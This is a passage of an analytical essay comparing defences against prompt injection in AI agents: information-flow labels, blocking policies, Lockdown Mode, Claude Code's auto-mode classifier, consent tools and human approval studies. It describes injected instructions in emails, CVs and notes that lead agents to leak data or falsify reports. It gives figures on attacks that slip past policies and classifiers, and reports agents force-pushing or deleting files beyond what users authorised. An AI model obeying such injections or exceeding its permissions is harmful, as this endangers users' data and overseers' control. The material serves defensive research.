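CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools, and the interpreter stores the answer with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and these records and returns allow or deny, with a reason.

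For the invoices, the program might read the ledger, use the quarantined model to extract the disputed invoice numbers from the note, leave those invoices out, add up the rest by supplier and email the totals. The instruction to copy raw rows reaches only the quarantined model, whose answer is stored in a variable meant for invoice numbers, so the program still adds up the rows. But if the note falsely lists the largest invoice as disputed, the total will be too low.

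The totals now depend partly on the note. A policy that requires trusted content in every email would block an email containing them, while a policy that requires only a trusted recipient would allow it. CaMeL lets the operator write either policy but doesn't specify which is correct.

Fixing the plan early also limits what the agent can do. The program can contain branches and loops, but the privileged model has to write them before it knows what the data will contain. It would struggle with a task that depends on the data, such as working through the to-do list. FIDES can open the list, but restrictions then apply.

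### What a correct check lets through

The guarantee depends on someone labelling the data correctly. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, they counted 152 successful attacks against a simple agent. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of their agents. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. An operator has no such list and has to work out which fields an outsider could write to. If they miss one, an action influenced by that field carries the label T and runs without an alarm.

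Policies can be wrong too. Aljumaily and colleagues checked 33 working variants of forbidden actions against rules of increasing strictness. The variants used tricks such as adding an address to a list of recipients or choosing a domain whose ending resembles a permitted one. A list of permitted tools let through 27 variants, simple checks on the arguments let through 18, hardened checks let through 6, and a rule that tied permissions to the user's task let through one. They also simulated incomplete versions of the strictest policy with an agent that obeys every injection. Average harm on a ten-point scale was 0.69 with the full policy, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 when that chance was 60%. The harm scores are assumptions, but the pattern is plausible because enforcing the remaining rules reliably doesn't make up for a missing one.

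Even a complete and correct policy permits some actions whose content is false. In the tests with real models, 14 attacks got past the strictest rule, all in one task. The user had asked for a report on pressure readings, and the injected text changed what the report said. The rule allowed the agent to write the report but could not check whether the pressure in it was correct. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that only change the agent's text, such as one that makes it recommend a particular destination. In the invoice case, an auditor could similarly receive summary totals, as the user asked, but with one of them wrong.

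The low rate on the other tasks was almost guaranteed, because the strictest rule permitted the same actions that the researchers counted as authorised when they scored the results. They acknowledge this. The experiment does show what kind of attack remains when somebody has specified a task's permissions perfectly.

### Label creep

The main objection to blocking is that it stops too much legitimate work. Suppose a user gives an agent five jobs: look up a delivery date on a supplier's website, book a meeting room, email the payroll total to the finance director, pay the rent and file some minutes. If the agent starts with the website, its context becomes untrusted, and the other four jobs are then treated as untrusted too, although none of them uses the delivery date. A "trusted action" rule would block all four. If the agent looks up the date last, it can complete the other jobs before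 its context becomes untrusted.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this spread in simulated teams of agents that pass information to each other. They defined utility loss as

L = tool calls that introduce or run under the restrictive label ÷ all tool calls.

In the example, L is 5/5 if the website comes first and 1/5 if it comes last. Each task in the simulation was a random network of tool calls in which some calls needed the output of others. The simulation contained no language model. An agent that received restricted information kept the label from then on. The labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data would spread in the same way because they combine by the same rule.

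To separate the effect of the team's layout from that of the task, the researchers subtracted the utility loss in an ideal layout, where agents had direct links exactly where the task needed them. With five agents, 20 tool calls and four sensitive calls, a layout that routed messages through a central coordinator lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal, and a ring lost about 3 points more than the ideal. A fully connected team matched the ideal because nothing passed through an agent that didn't need it. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between link density and utility loss reached −0.96.

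More agents also meant less loss, since each agent's separate context limits the spread. But a fully connected team of five has 10 links to monitor, and a team of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues recommend sparser random networks as a compromise and cite one type that should need 70% fewer links than full connection. The five-agent network of that type in their experiment had 7 of the 10 possible links, which is only 30% fewer.

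The researchers' measure probably overstates the practical damage, because it counts every call under a restrictive label as a loss, even though many would be harmless reads that a sensible policy permits. It also assumes that nobody removes labels. Still, some loss remained in the ideal layout, and the researchers conclude that good design alone cannot prevent it.

### Keeping labels from spreading

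One reply from supporters of blocking is to isolate untrusted content, as FIDES does with variables. Separate agents can also provide this isolation. In the example, another agent could look up the delivery date to keep untrusted data out of the main agent's context. When Gregory and colleagues gave the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents instead of spreading them across agents, utility loss fell in every layout they tried.

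Narrower labels also help. FIDES can label the fields of an email separately, so an untrusted message body doesn't affect the label on a timestamp that the sender could not have forged. Costa and colleagues also cite research on identifying which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerating the answer from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. An easier option they mention is to relabel a document as trusted once an injection detector has passed it. That would let the agent do more work, but the guarantee would depend on the detector's accuracy.

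The agent can also take the policy into account when it plans. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to do this. Its planner sees the labels and the policy for each tool. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it intends to take next. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or read it without endorsement if no consequential action will follow.

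Nikolaou and colleagues add a check to CaMeL that runs before any tool does. It translates the program into a model of its possible paths and tests these against the policy. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair the program. The check also allows rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Because the translation simplifies loops, the check can reject some safe programs.

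### What blocking costs in completed tasks

In 2025 tests, blocking reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, in some cases sharply. When Costa and colleagues enforced their policies on a simple GPT-4o agent, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. With the same policies, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The kind of task explains much of the drop, since over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

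Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to blocking. They set a defended agent that receives no human help against an undefended agent that may do anything, whereas real products often stop the undefended agent for approval before each consequential action. They propose two measures that count those interruptions. For each task, let v be the number of tool calls that break the policy and would need a person's approval. Then

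- human-in-the-loop load = the sum of v over all completed tasks
- TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed with v no greater than k

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent completes one task with no such calls, completes another with two, and fails a third after five. Its load is 2, its TCR@0 is one third and its TCR@2 is two thirds.

Their results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini were as follows. The load for Prudentia is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

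| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Simple agent with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

A blocking rule prevents some work, but by this accounting it also saves work, because the system doesn't have to ask anyone before running an action that passes the rule. With the model o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks at a load of 19.2, while FIDES completed 75.7% at a load of 36.8.

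The load leaves out failed tasks, so the five requests in the third task of the small example don't count, though a person would have had to deal with at least some of them. Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks because a user would probably notice that the agent was getting nowhere and stop it. That is reasonable, but the load therefore understates how often the prompt would appear.

Prudentia did best on WASP, a benchmark of agents that use a web browser. It needed no approvals and blocked every attack. When the agent ran without labels, attacks diverted it in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the benchmark has only two kinds of user task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to act on what strangers have written.

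The other recent evaluation, by Aljumaily and colleagues, found that blocking caused almost no loss in task completion. With the larger of the two models tested, the agent completed 99% of harmless runs with or without the strictest rule. With the smaller model, the rule raised completion from 50% to 71% because it also stopped unauthorised actions that the model took without any attack. However, the researchers had written exact permissions for each of 13 tasks. Somebody would have to write equally exact permissions for whatever a real user might ask, and the completion rates don't account for that work.

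These results suggest that blocking makes an agent only slightly less useful when it can choose its steps without reading untrusted text, but much less useful when the user wants it to act on that text. Models have improved a lot since o3-mini and o4-mini, and a better planner should make fewer mistakes with hidden variables. But some requests will still require the agent to follow instructions in a stranger's message.

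### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a form of blocking that doesn't use data labels. It limits outbound network requests, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. Browsing still works but relies on cached copies of pages, so that an attacker cannot use a live request to carry private data out, according to *How OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk Labels Change ChatGPT Security*. OpenAI's link dialog asks the user whether to open an unverified address, but Lockdown Mode doesn't need to ask because it removes the live request.

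OpenAI introduced the setting for higher-risk users. By June 2026 it was rolling out to eligible personal accounts, including free ones (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*).

Switching off whole channels avoids label creep, and nobody has to decide which data is trusted. But the setting cannot distinguish between two uses of the same channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. The same would apply to an email app that an administrator left available in Lockdown Mode. The agent could send the auditor either version of report.csv, and switching the app off would block both. Cached pages can also contain injected text, so an attacker can still mislead the agent, although the setting restricts what the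 agent can then leak.

### When the approver can lift the block

Letting a person make exceptions would restore most of the usefulness that blocking gives up. Prudentia completes 59.1% of tasks alone, and the additional tasks it can complete with help depend on such exceptions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person approves every legitimate exception and stops every attack. No people took part in their experiments, so the figures measure how often an approver would have to decide, but not how well they would do it.

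If the approver can override the rule, the guarantee no longer covers the actions that the rule refuses, which are the suspicious ones. An attacker can again try to persuade the approver, and the approver in the invoice case again needs to know what is in the file. Endorsing the vendor's note carries the same risk.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated what happens when the approver is the only safeguard against a fully hijacked agent. Their simulated approver caught 90% of forbidden requests at first and a smaller share as requests accumulated. With unlimited requests, a severe action got through in every episode. A severe action got through in 17.3% of episodes when the system automatically refused every request after the first, and in 37.4% when it did so after the second. These percentages depend on assumptions about the approver, but a cap on requests would help under almost any assumptions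 because it limits how many times the agent can try.

In another design in the same simulation, the approver could block actions that the rule allowed but couldn't override its refusals. No severe action got through, and average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 because the approver caught some of the false reports. With this design, a careless approver can do no worse than the rule alone. However, the design doesn't recover any of the legitimate work that the rule blocks, which people want an override to do.

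## The case for letting automatic checks decide and asking people rarely

Adding a human approver to a blocking rule makes an agent safer if the approver can refuse actions the rule permits but can't allow actions it blocks. Someone still has to choose which permitted actions are worth the approver's time. Supporters of a third view want software to decide on every proposed action it can, and a person to review only the rest.

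In the invoice example, a fixed rule can decide whether the auditor may read the ledger, because the system has a list of permitted readers. The rule can't apply the instruction "summary totals only", which the user typed for this one job. An automated reviewer can compare that instruction with what the agent proposes, so it could allow legitimate totals that a rule based only on trust labels would block. But neither the rule nor the reviewer can decide whether a total drawn from a single invoice counts as a summary, so on this view the system should ask a person.

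A system that asks for approval twice a day can show the approver a file's whole history, which few people would read on the two-hundredth request of a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of requests to run individual actions but 39% of the agent's plans. This gap is consistent with people reviewing more carefully when they are asked less often, but it doesn't prove that they do, since people also reject plans they merely dislike, and most single commands are probably harmless.

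A hijacked agent also has to get past the rule and the reviewer before it can ask a person for approval, so it has less chance of wearing that person down with repeated requests.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode in Claude Code does much of this. It works as follows, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the current documentation.

1. A probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context. The warning goes to the agent, not to a person, and the suspicious text still goes through.
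2. Fixed rules settle what they can. Users and companies can write rules that allow an action, deny it or force a prompt. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder need no further review. Auto mode suspends any existing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges most of what remains, including shell commands and network requests. It compares each action with a list of things to block and with what the user authorised.
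4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

The classifier makes up to two passes. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second runs only on actions the first flagged, and reasons at more length. Anthropic tested both passes on three sets of actions.

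| Actions tested | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards.

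In August 2026, Anthropic described a category of actions that the classifier is "designed to never approve". It covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own categories. This protection is weaker than a blocking rule because a model still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category. A user can lift other blocks by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Saying "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a code repository) isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch.

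Suppose the user in the invoice example runs the job in auto mode with an email tool attached. Anthropic's documentation lists a default block on sending sensitive details to a recipient unless the user's own message authorised sending those details to that recipient. The classifier also treats "summary totals only" as a boundary. It never receives the vendor's note, but it does receive the command that built report.csv, so it may detect that the agent copied rows instead of adding them up. The classifier has to reread the restriction at every check, so the boundary no longer applies if the software compresses a long conversation and drops that sentence. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

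On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions of Claude Code on every plan. The documentation identifies changes by version number, so some may predate the October announcement. Users still could not adjust the limits of three and 20 blocks. The default classifier had changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the error rates in the table are for an older classifier.

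Unattended runs often have nobody available to approve an action. Auto mode originally ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

### Choosing which permitted actions to show a person

Auto mode goes back to asking a person after repeated refusals. Trust labels can also be used to decide when to ask, because they can identify permitted actions that untrusted data may have influenced. In a November 2026 simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues compared using these labels to decide when to ask with using severity. The simulated agent was fully hijacked and tried every attack available to it.

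Each tool had a severity score out of ten: 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email, 8 for running a shell command and 9 for changing an equipment setting. Two designs used a formula as the reviewer instead of a person. The first added this reviewer to the strictest blocking rule and showed it every permitted action scoring 8 or more. The second also showed it any permitted action scoring 3 or more once the agent had read untrusted data.

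| Design | Average harm (out of 10) | Attacks that succeeded | Requests per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rule alone | 0.69 | 23.1% | 0 |
| Rule and review by severity | 0.69 | 23.1% | 0.31 |
| Rule and review by severity and trust label | 0.26 | 8.7% | 0.57 |

Review by severity alone stopped no additional attacks because the rule had already blocked every forbidden action scoring 8 or more. The remaining attacks used permitted, low-severity tools to write a false report or put a phishing link in an email. The reviewer saw only legitimate actions, so the requests just wasted the reviewer's time.

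That result depends on the policy being complete. When each part of the policy had an 80% chance of being present, review by severity cut average harm from 1.62 to 1.36, and review by both cut it to 0.80. Severity is therefore a sensible trigger for operators who suspect gaps in their policy, and most operators probably should suspect them.

Further runs support asking less often. When the simulated reviewer saw every permitted action scoring 3 or more, whatever its label, harm was 0.26, with 0.93 requests per harmless task. When the reviewer saw only labelled actions and the most severe of the others, harm was 0.19, with 0.38 requests. Harm was slightly lower with fewer requests because the reviewer became less accurate as requests accumulated. If the system lost track of every label, harm rose to 0.69, the same as with the rule alone. With a weaker rule, cutting back on severity reviews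 let severe actions through in 7.7% of episodes instead of 1.7% when the labels failed.

The simulated reviewer was as likely to catch a false report as any other forbidden action, but a real person asked to approve saving a report on pressure readings may not know what the pressure was. The fall from 0.69 to 0.26 shows how much a well-informed reviewer could contribute, and the main difficulty is keeping reviewers well informed.

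### Choosing when to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. The agent carries out a task in steps, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. In the paper's shopping task, each of eight steps succeeds 87.5% of the time, so the chance of completing all eight without an error is only 34%. Checking after every step is tedious, but a user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole history for the mistake and redo much of the work.

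Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = cⱼ + P·V(j) + Σ Fₘ·[Dₘ + fₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j, and

- cⱼ is the time that the check takes
- P is the chance that every step since the last check was correct
- Fₘ is the chance that step m was the first wrong one
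- Dₘ is the time the user needs to find the mistake, fₘ the time to explain the correction, and Rₘ the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j
- V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks j, so it gives the best expected time from a verified step i.

If pₘ is the chance that step m succeeds, P is the product of pᵢ₊₁ through pⱼ, and Fₘ is the product of pᵢ₊₁ through pₘ₋₁, multiplied by 1 − pₘ. A program works backwards from the final step to find the best schedule. The correction time fₘ doesn't affect that schedule, because the user has to correct every mistake no matter when they find it. As a rule, checks can be further apart when steps are reliable and need to be closer together when rework is slow.

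Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks. Most of the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, which the schedule shortened by about 29%. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. The experiment did not test checking after every step, so it doesn't show whether a few checks are better than many.

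The model needs changes before it can schedule approvals of risky actions. Its checks happen after the steps have run, which works for a shopping cart but is too late to stop an email to the auditor. It also assumes that users will recognise a mistake when they see it. In an earlier study by the same researchers, eight people supervised real agents over 40 trials and failed to identify an existing error in five. An attacker might also target the steps that normally succeed, which the schedule checks least. Zhou and colleagues suggest including lost money, privacy and other harms in the model's measure of how bad a mistake is, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

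### Asking once for a range of actions

A single answer can also cover many later actions. "Always allow" buttons already work this way, but a user who clicks one for a file-search tool may permit it to search every folder on the computer. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash to let people set narrower limits. It describes each action by four properties:

φ = (source, destination, sensitivity, effects).

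A later action runs without a prompt if all four of its properties fall within a range the user has approved (φ ⊑ φ′, where φ′ is the approved range). Suppose a user lets the agent read files in a sales folder. Reading another file there needs no prompt, but deleting one exceeds the permitted effects, and searching the home folder exceeds the permitted source. In either case, ConLeash prompts the user again and offers a choice of ranges, such as this file or the whole folder. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and no later approval overrides them. A language model translates actions and prohibitions into this scheme, and fixed logic makes the decision.

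The sensitivity label marks private data, not untrusted sources, but like a trust label, it also applies to anything the agent makes from that data. In the invoice example, if the user had agreed to let the agent email non-sensitive files from one folder to the auditor, that consent would cover report.csv whether it held totals or raw rows. If the user had marked the ledger as sensitive, ConLeash would prompt the user again in either case.

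Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, 13 of whom said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons. The ranges they approved let 41.9% of the agent's actions run without a prompt. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen people preferred it to the usual buttons.

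The tasks included requests that overreached, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors after the user had asked for an update to one company. The reported results cover which kinds of permission people granted and show that people will use bounded consent, but they don't show how often people approved the overreaching requests. One of the researchers moderated every session by video call, which may have made participants more favorable to the new design.

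### Objections to automated reviewers

Critics point out that an automated reviewer is itself a model, so injected text might mislead it too. Anthropic tries to prevent this by withholding tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier. If a file tells the agent to post passwords to a website, the classifier receives only the attempt to post them, which the user never requested. An attacker can still influence the wording of the command, and the probe has to read the untrusted text.

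Without the text of tool results, the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the job's name from a database or invented it. It also couldn't see that a new bank account number came from a supplier's email. Later versions of Claude Code let developers attach notes to tool results for the classifier to read. These notes could include a trust label, but a note that copied text from an email would again expose the classifier to untrusted text.

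Attack tests give this reply some support. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so it had almost nothing to stop. The result for OpenAI's Codex is more informative. Its automated reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a large improvement that still leaves considerable risk. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

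A harder objection is that users never see some of the classifier's mistakes. Claude Code notifies the user when the classifier blocks an action, but a dangerous action that it wrongly allows runs without a notification. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push, which a user could reasonably believe they had never agreed to.

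Defenders of automatic checks answer that people miss dangerous actions too, and Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked far more planted commands than paid testers did. Engineers can also measure a classifier's mistakes and correct them. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

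Such tests cover only mistakes that somebody thought to define. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real agent sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously authorised. Auto mode stopped six of these actions, and ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary, and many of the 291 actions may have been harmless. One deleted a folder in a project other than the one the user had opened to the agent. Anthropic's later documentation lists irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session among the actions blocked by default, so a newer version of auto mode might have stopped that deletion, but the older version would not have prompted the user.

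Responsibility is also harder to assign when an automated reviewer approves a bad payment, because the user set the task, the company chose the settings and the vendor built the model. If a person approved the payment, there is at least that person's decision to examine. Fourteen of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study would use auto mode only for low-stakes work, and one would not use it at all. All 16 sided with ConLeash when told that auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask. They tried only ConLeash in the study, and their answers concern trust more than liability, but the answers suggest that people want a say when their own data is at stake.

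Supporters can reply that a reflexive click is a poor basis for holding anyone responsible, and that users keep real control through the rules they write. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The supporters' reply is stronger when the user deliberately chose the automated reviewer than when auto mode is the default and the user's only introduction to it was a notice at the start of a session. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, by starting their Claude Code sessions with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

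## Whether provenance information changes what people approve

Automated reviewers still leave some decisions to a person, and the case for provenance warnings depends on that person deciding better after learning where the data came from. One experiment comes close to testing this. Hossain and colleagues compared their Consent Ledger with three simpler screens for approving agent actions, and participants approved fewer forbidden actions as the screens showed them more information. But the screens that showed an action's history also added other details, so we can't tell how much the history contributed. Much larger field experiments with email suggest that telling people a message came from outside has less effect than telling them it looks dangerous.

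### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen, but they don't say whether the assignment was random. After two practice trials, each volunteer decided on 12 proposals, six harmless and six malicious, in a session of about 20 minutes. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some workflows had as many as 12 steps.

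The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log added the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done. The Ledger organised the same facts around the action's consequence.

| | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Chronological log | Consent Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
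| Forbidden proposals approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless proposals approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

People who saw the conventional prompt, which is similar to those in many products, approved more than half of the forbidden actions. The Ledger more than halved that rate, but its users still approved 29 of 120 forbidden actions, even though the screen showed both the restriction and the consequence. They also took about twice as long over each decision and found the work considerably more demanding than people with the conventional prompt did.

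Hossain and colleagues formally compared only the Ledger and the log, using a statistical model that accounts for repeated decisions by the same person and repeated use of the same scenario. They estimated that the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% chance that the true difference is in that range, which includes zero. For legitimate approvals, the estimate is 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. The gain in speed is a little clearer. Decisions were an estimated 5.4 seconds faster with the Ledger, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

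The experiment was too small to settle the matter. If the true rates were 32.5% and 24.2%, a study would need about 455 forbidden proposals per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, even if every decision were independent. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per screen. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

### What the ladder of screens leaves out

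No step in this sequence adds provenance information alone. The log is the first step to include the agent's history, but it also introduces the user's restriction. The unsafe approval rate fell by 10.8 points at that step, and either addition could account for the whole fall.

The two facts may also work only in combination, since raw rows in the file are a reason to refuse only if the approver remembers the restriction to "summary totals only". To find out, Hossain and colleagues would have needed two more screens, one with just the restriction and one with just the history.

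The largest single fall, 11.7 points, came from adding the exact details of the action, which are not provenance information. Designers who want fewer bad approvals could start by showing people details such as which file is going to whom.

The breakdown by type of violation also fails to single out provenance. Hossain and colleagues report it only for the log and the Ledger:

| Forbidden proposals | Approved with the log | Approved with the Ledger |
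|---|---|---|
| Evident from the action itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Evident only from earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Dependent on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The last row overlaps with the others. With the Ledger, approvals fell by about 9 points on violations that depend on earlier steps and by 7.5 points on violations visible in the action itself. If the Ledger helped by linking the history to the action, most of its effect should have been on the first kind. It did no better than the log on violations that ran through several steps, where an account of the file's origins should be most useful. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that approvers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Each row has so few cases that the pattern could easily be due to chance.

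Participants also saw only correct statements. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor behind the Ledger flagged 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps and missed the other 11, so an approver in real use would sometimes not see the statement they needed.

### Better judgement or more refusals

Both approval rates fell with each richer screen, so people may have judged better or just become warier.

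Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that the approver forms an impression of how suspicious each proposal is, and it represents that impression as a score. Forbidden proposals score higher on average than permitted ones, but the two groups overlap. The approver refuses any proposal whose score exceeds some threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is how far the threshold lies above or below the midpoint between those averages. A positive criterion means that the approver leans towards approving.

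Let H be the share of forbidden proposals that people refuse and F the share of harmless proposals that they refuse. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

With the conventional prompt, people refused 45.0% of forbidden proposals and 8.3% of harmless ones. The z values are −0.126 and −1.383, which give a d′ of 1.26 and a criterion of 0.75. The same calculation for all four screens gives:

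| | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Chronological log | Consent Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

These figures are calculated from the pooled counts, and Hossain and colleagues did not do this analysis themselves. On these numbers, people became both better at telling the two kinds of proposal apart and more inclined to refuse.

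If people's discrimination had stayed at 1.26 and only their criterion had fallen to the Ledger's level, they would have approved about 33% of forbidden proposals and 79% of harmless ones. If only their discrimination had improved, they would have approved about 45% of forbidden proposals and 95% of harmless ones. So most of the fall in forbidden approvals from 55% came from people being more ready to refuse, while harmless approvals fell so little because people also discriminated better.

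The evidence for more refusals is also firmer than the evidence for better discrimination. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the improvement in d′ from the conventional prompt to the Ledger is −0.02 to 1.06, which just includes zero. The interval for the fall in the criterion is 0.30 to 0.84. Both intervals should be wider, because each person made 12 decisions, so the decisions are not independent. From the log to the Ledger, d′ improves by 0.17, with an interval of −0.35 to 0.69, which is too wide to show whether the Ledger helps people discriminate better than the log does.

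Pooling data from lenient and strict approvers tends to make discrimination look worse than it is for a typical person, and the size of this error may differ between screens.

Other measures suggest that judgement improved somewhat. Comprehension rose with each screen, from 57.1% to 81.7%. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, fell from 0.210 to 0.143 (zero is perfect). But people can understand a screen better and still respond mostly by refusing more often.

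Refusing more often was reasonable in this experiment, because half of the proposals were malicious and people with the conventional prompt were far too lenient given that share. At work, where most proposals are harmless, the same shift would mostly stop actions that the user wanted.

### Noticing that an agent has been hijacked

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether people notice anything wrong when an attacker has compromised their agent. The team, which is not the one that built ConLeash, recruited 303 people through the research platform Prolific to work in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with working email, documents and code. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, all of which contained an attack. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked candidates. In another, an email made the agent send personal information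 to the attacker and then delete the evidence.

The researchers compared three warnings:

- a disclaimer that appeared once, at the start
- a reminder, with an icon, beside each of the agent's responses
- an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, and that the user had to acknowledge

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The share who answered "yes" or "unsure" was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The share who described the attack correctly was smaller and seems to have risen from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert, although one passage of the paper reports these figures as the share who noticed something.

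These rates are low for people who mostly had degrees and used language models every day or frequently. The study had no group without a warning, so it can't show how much effect any of the warnings had. The disclaimer group is fairly close to a control group, because only 24% of its members noticed the disclaimer.

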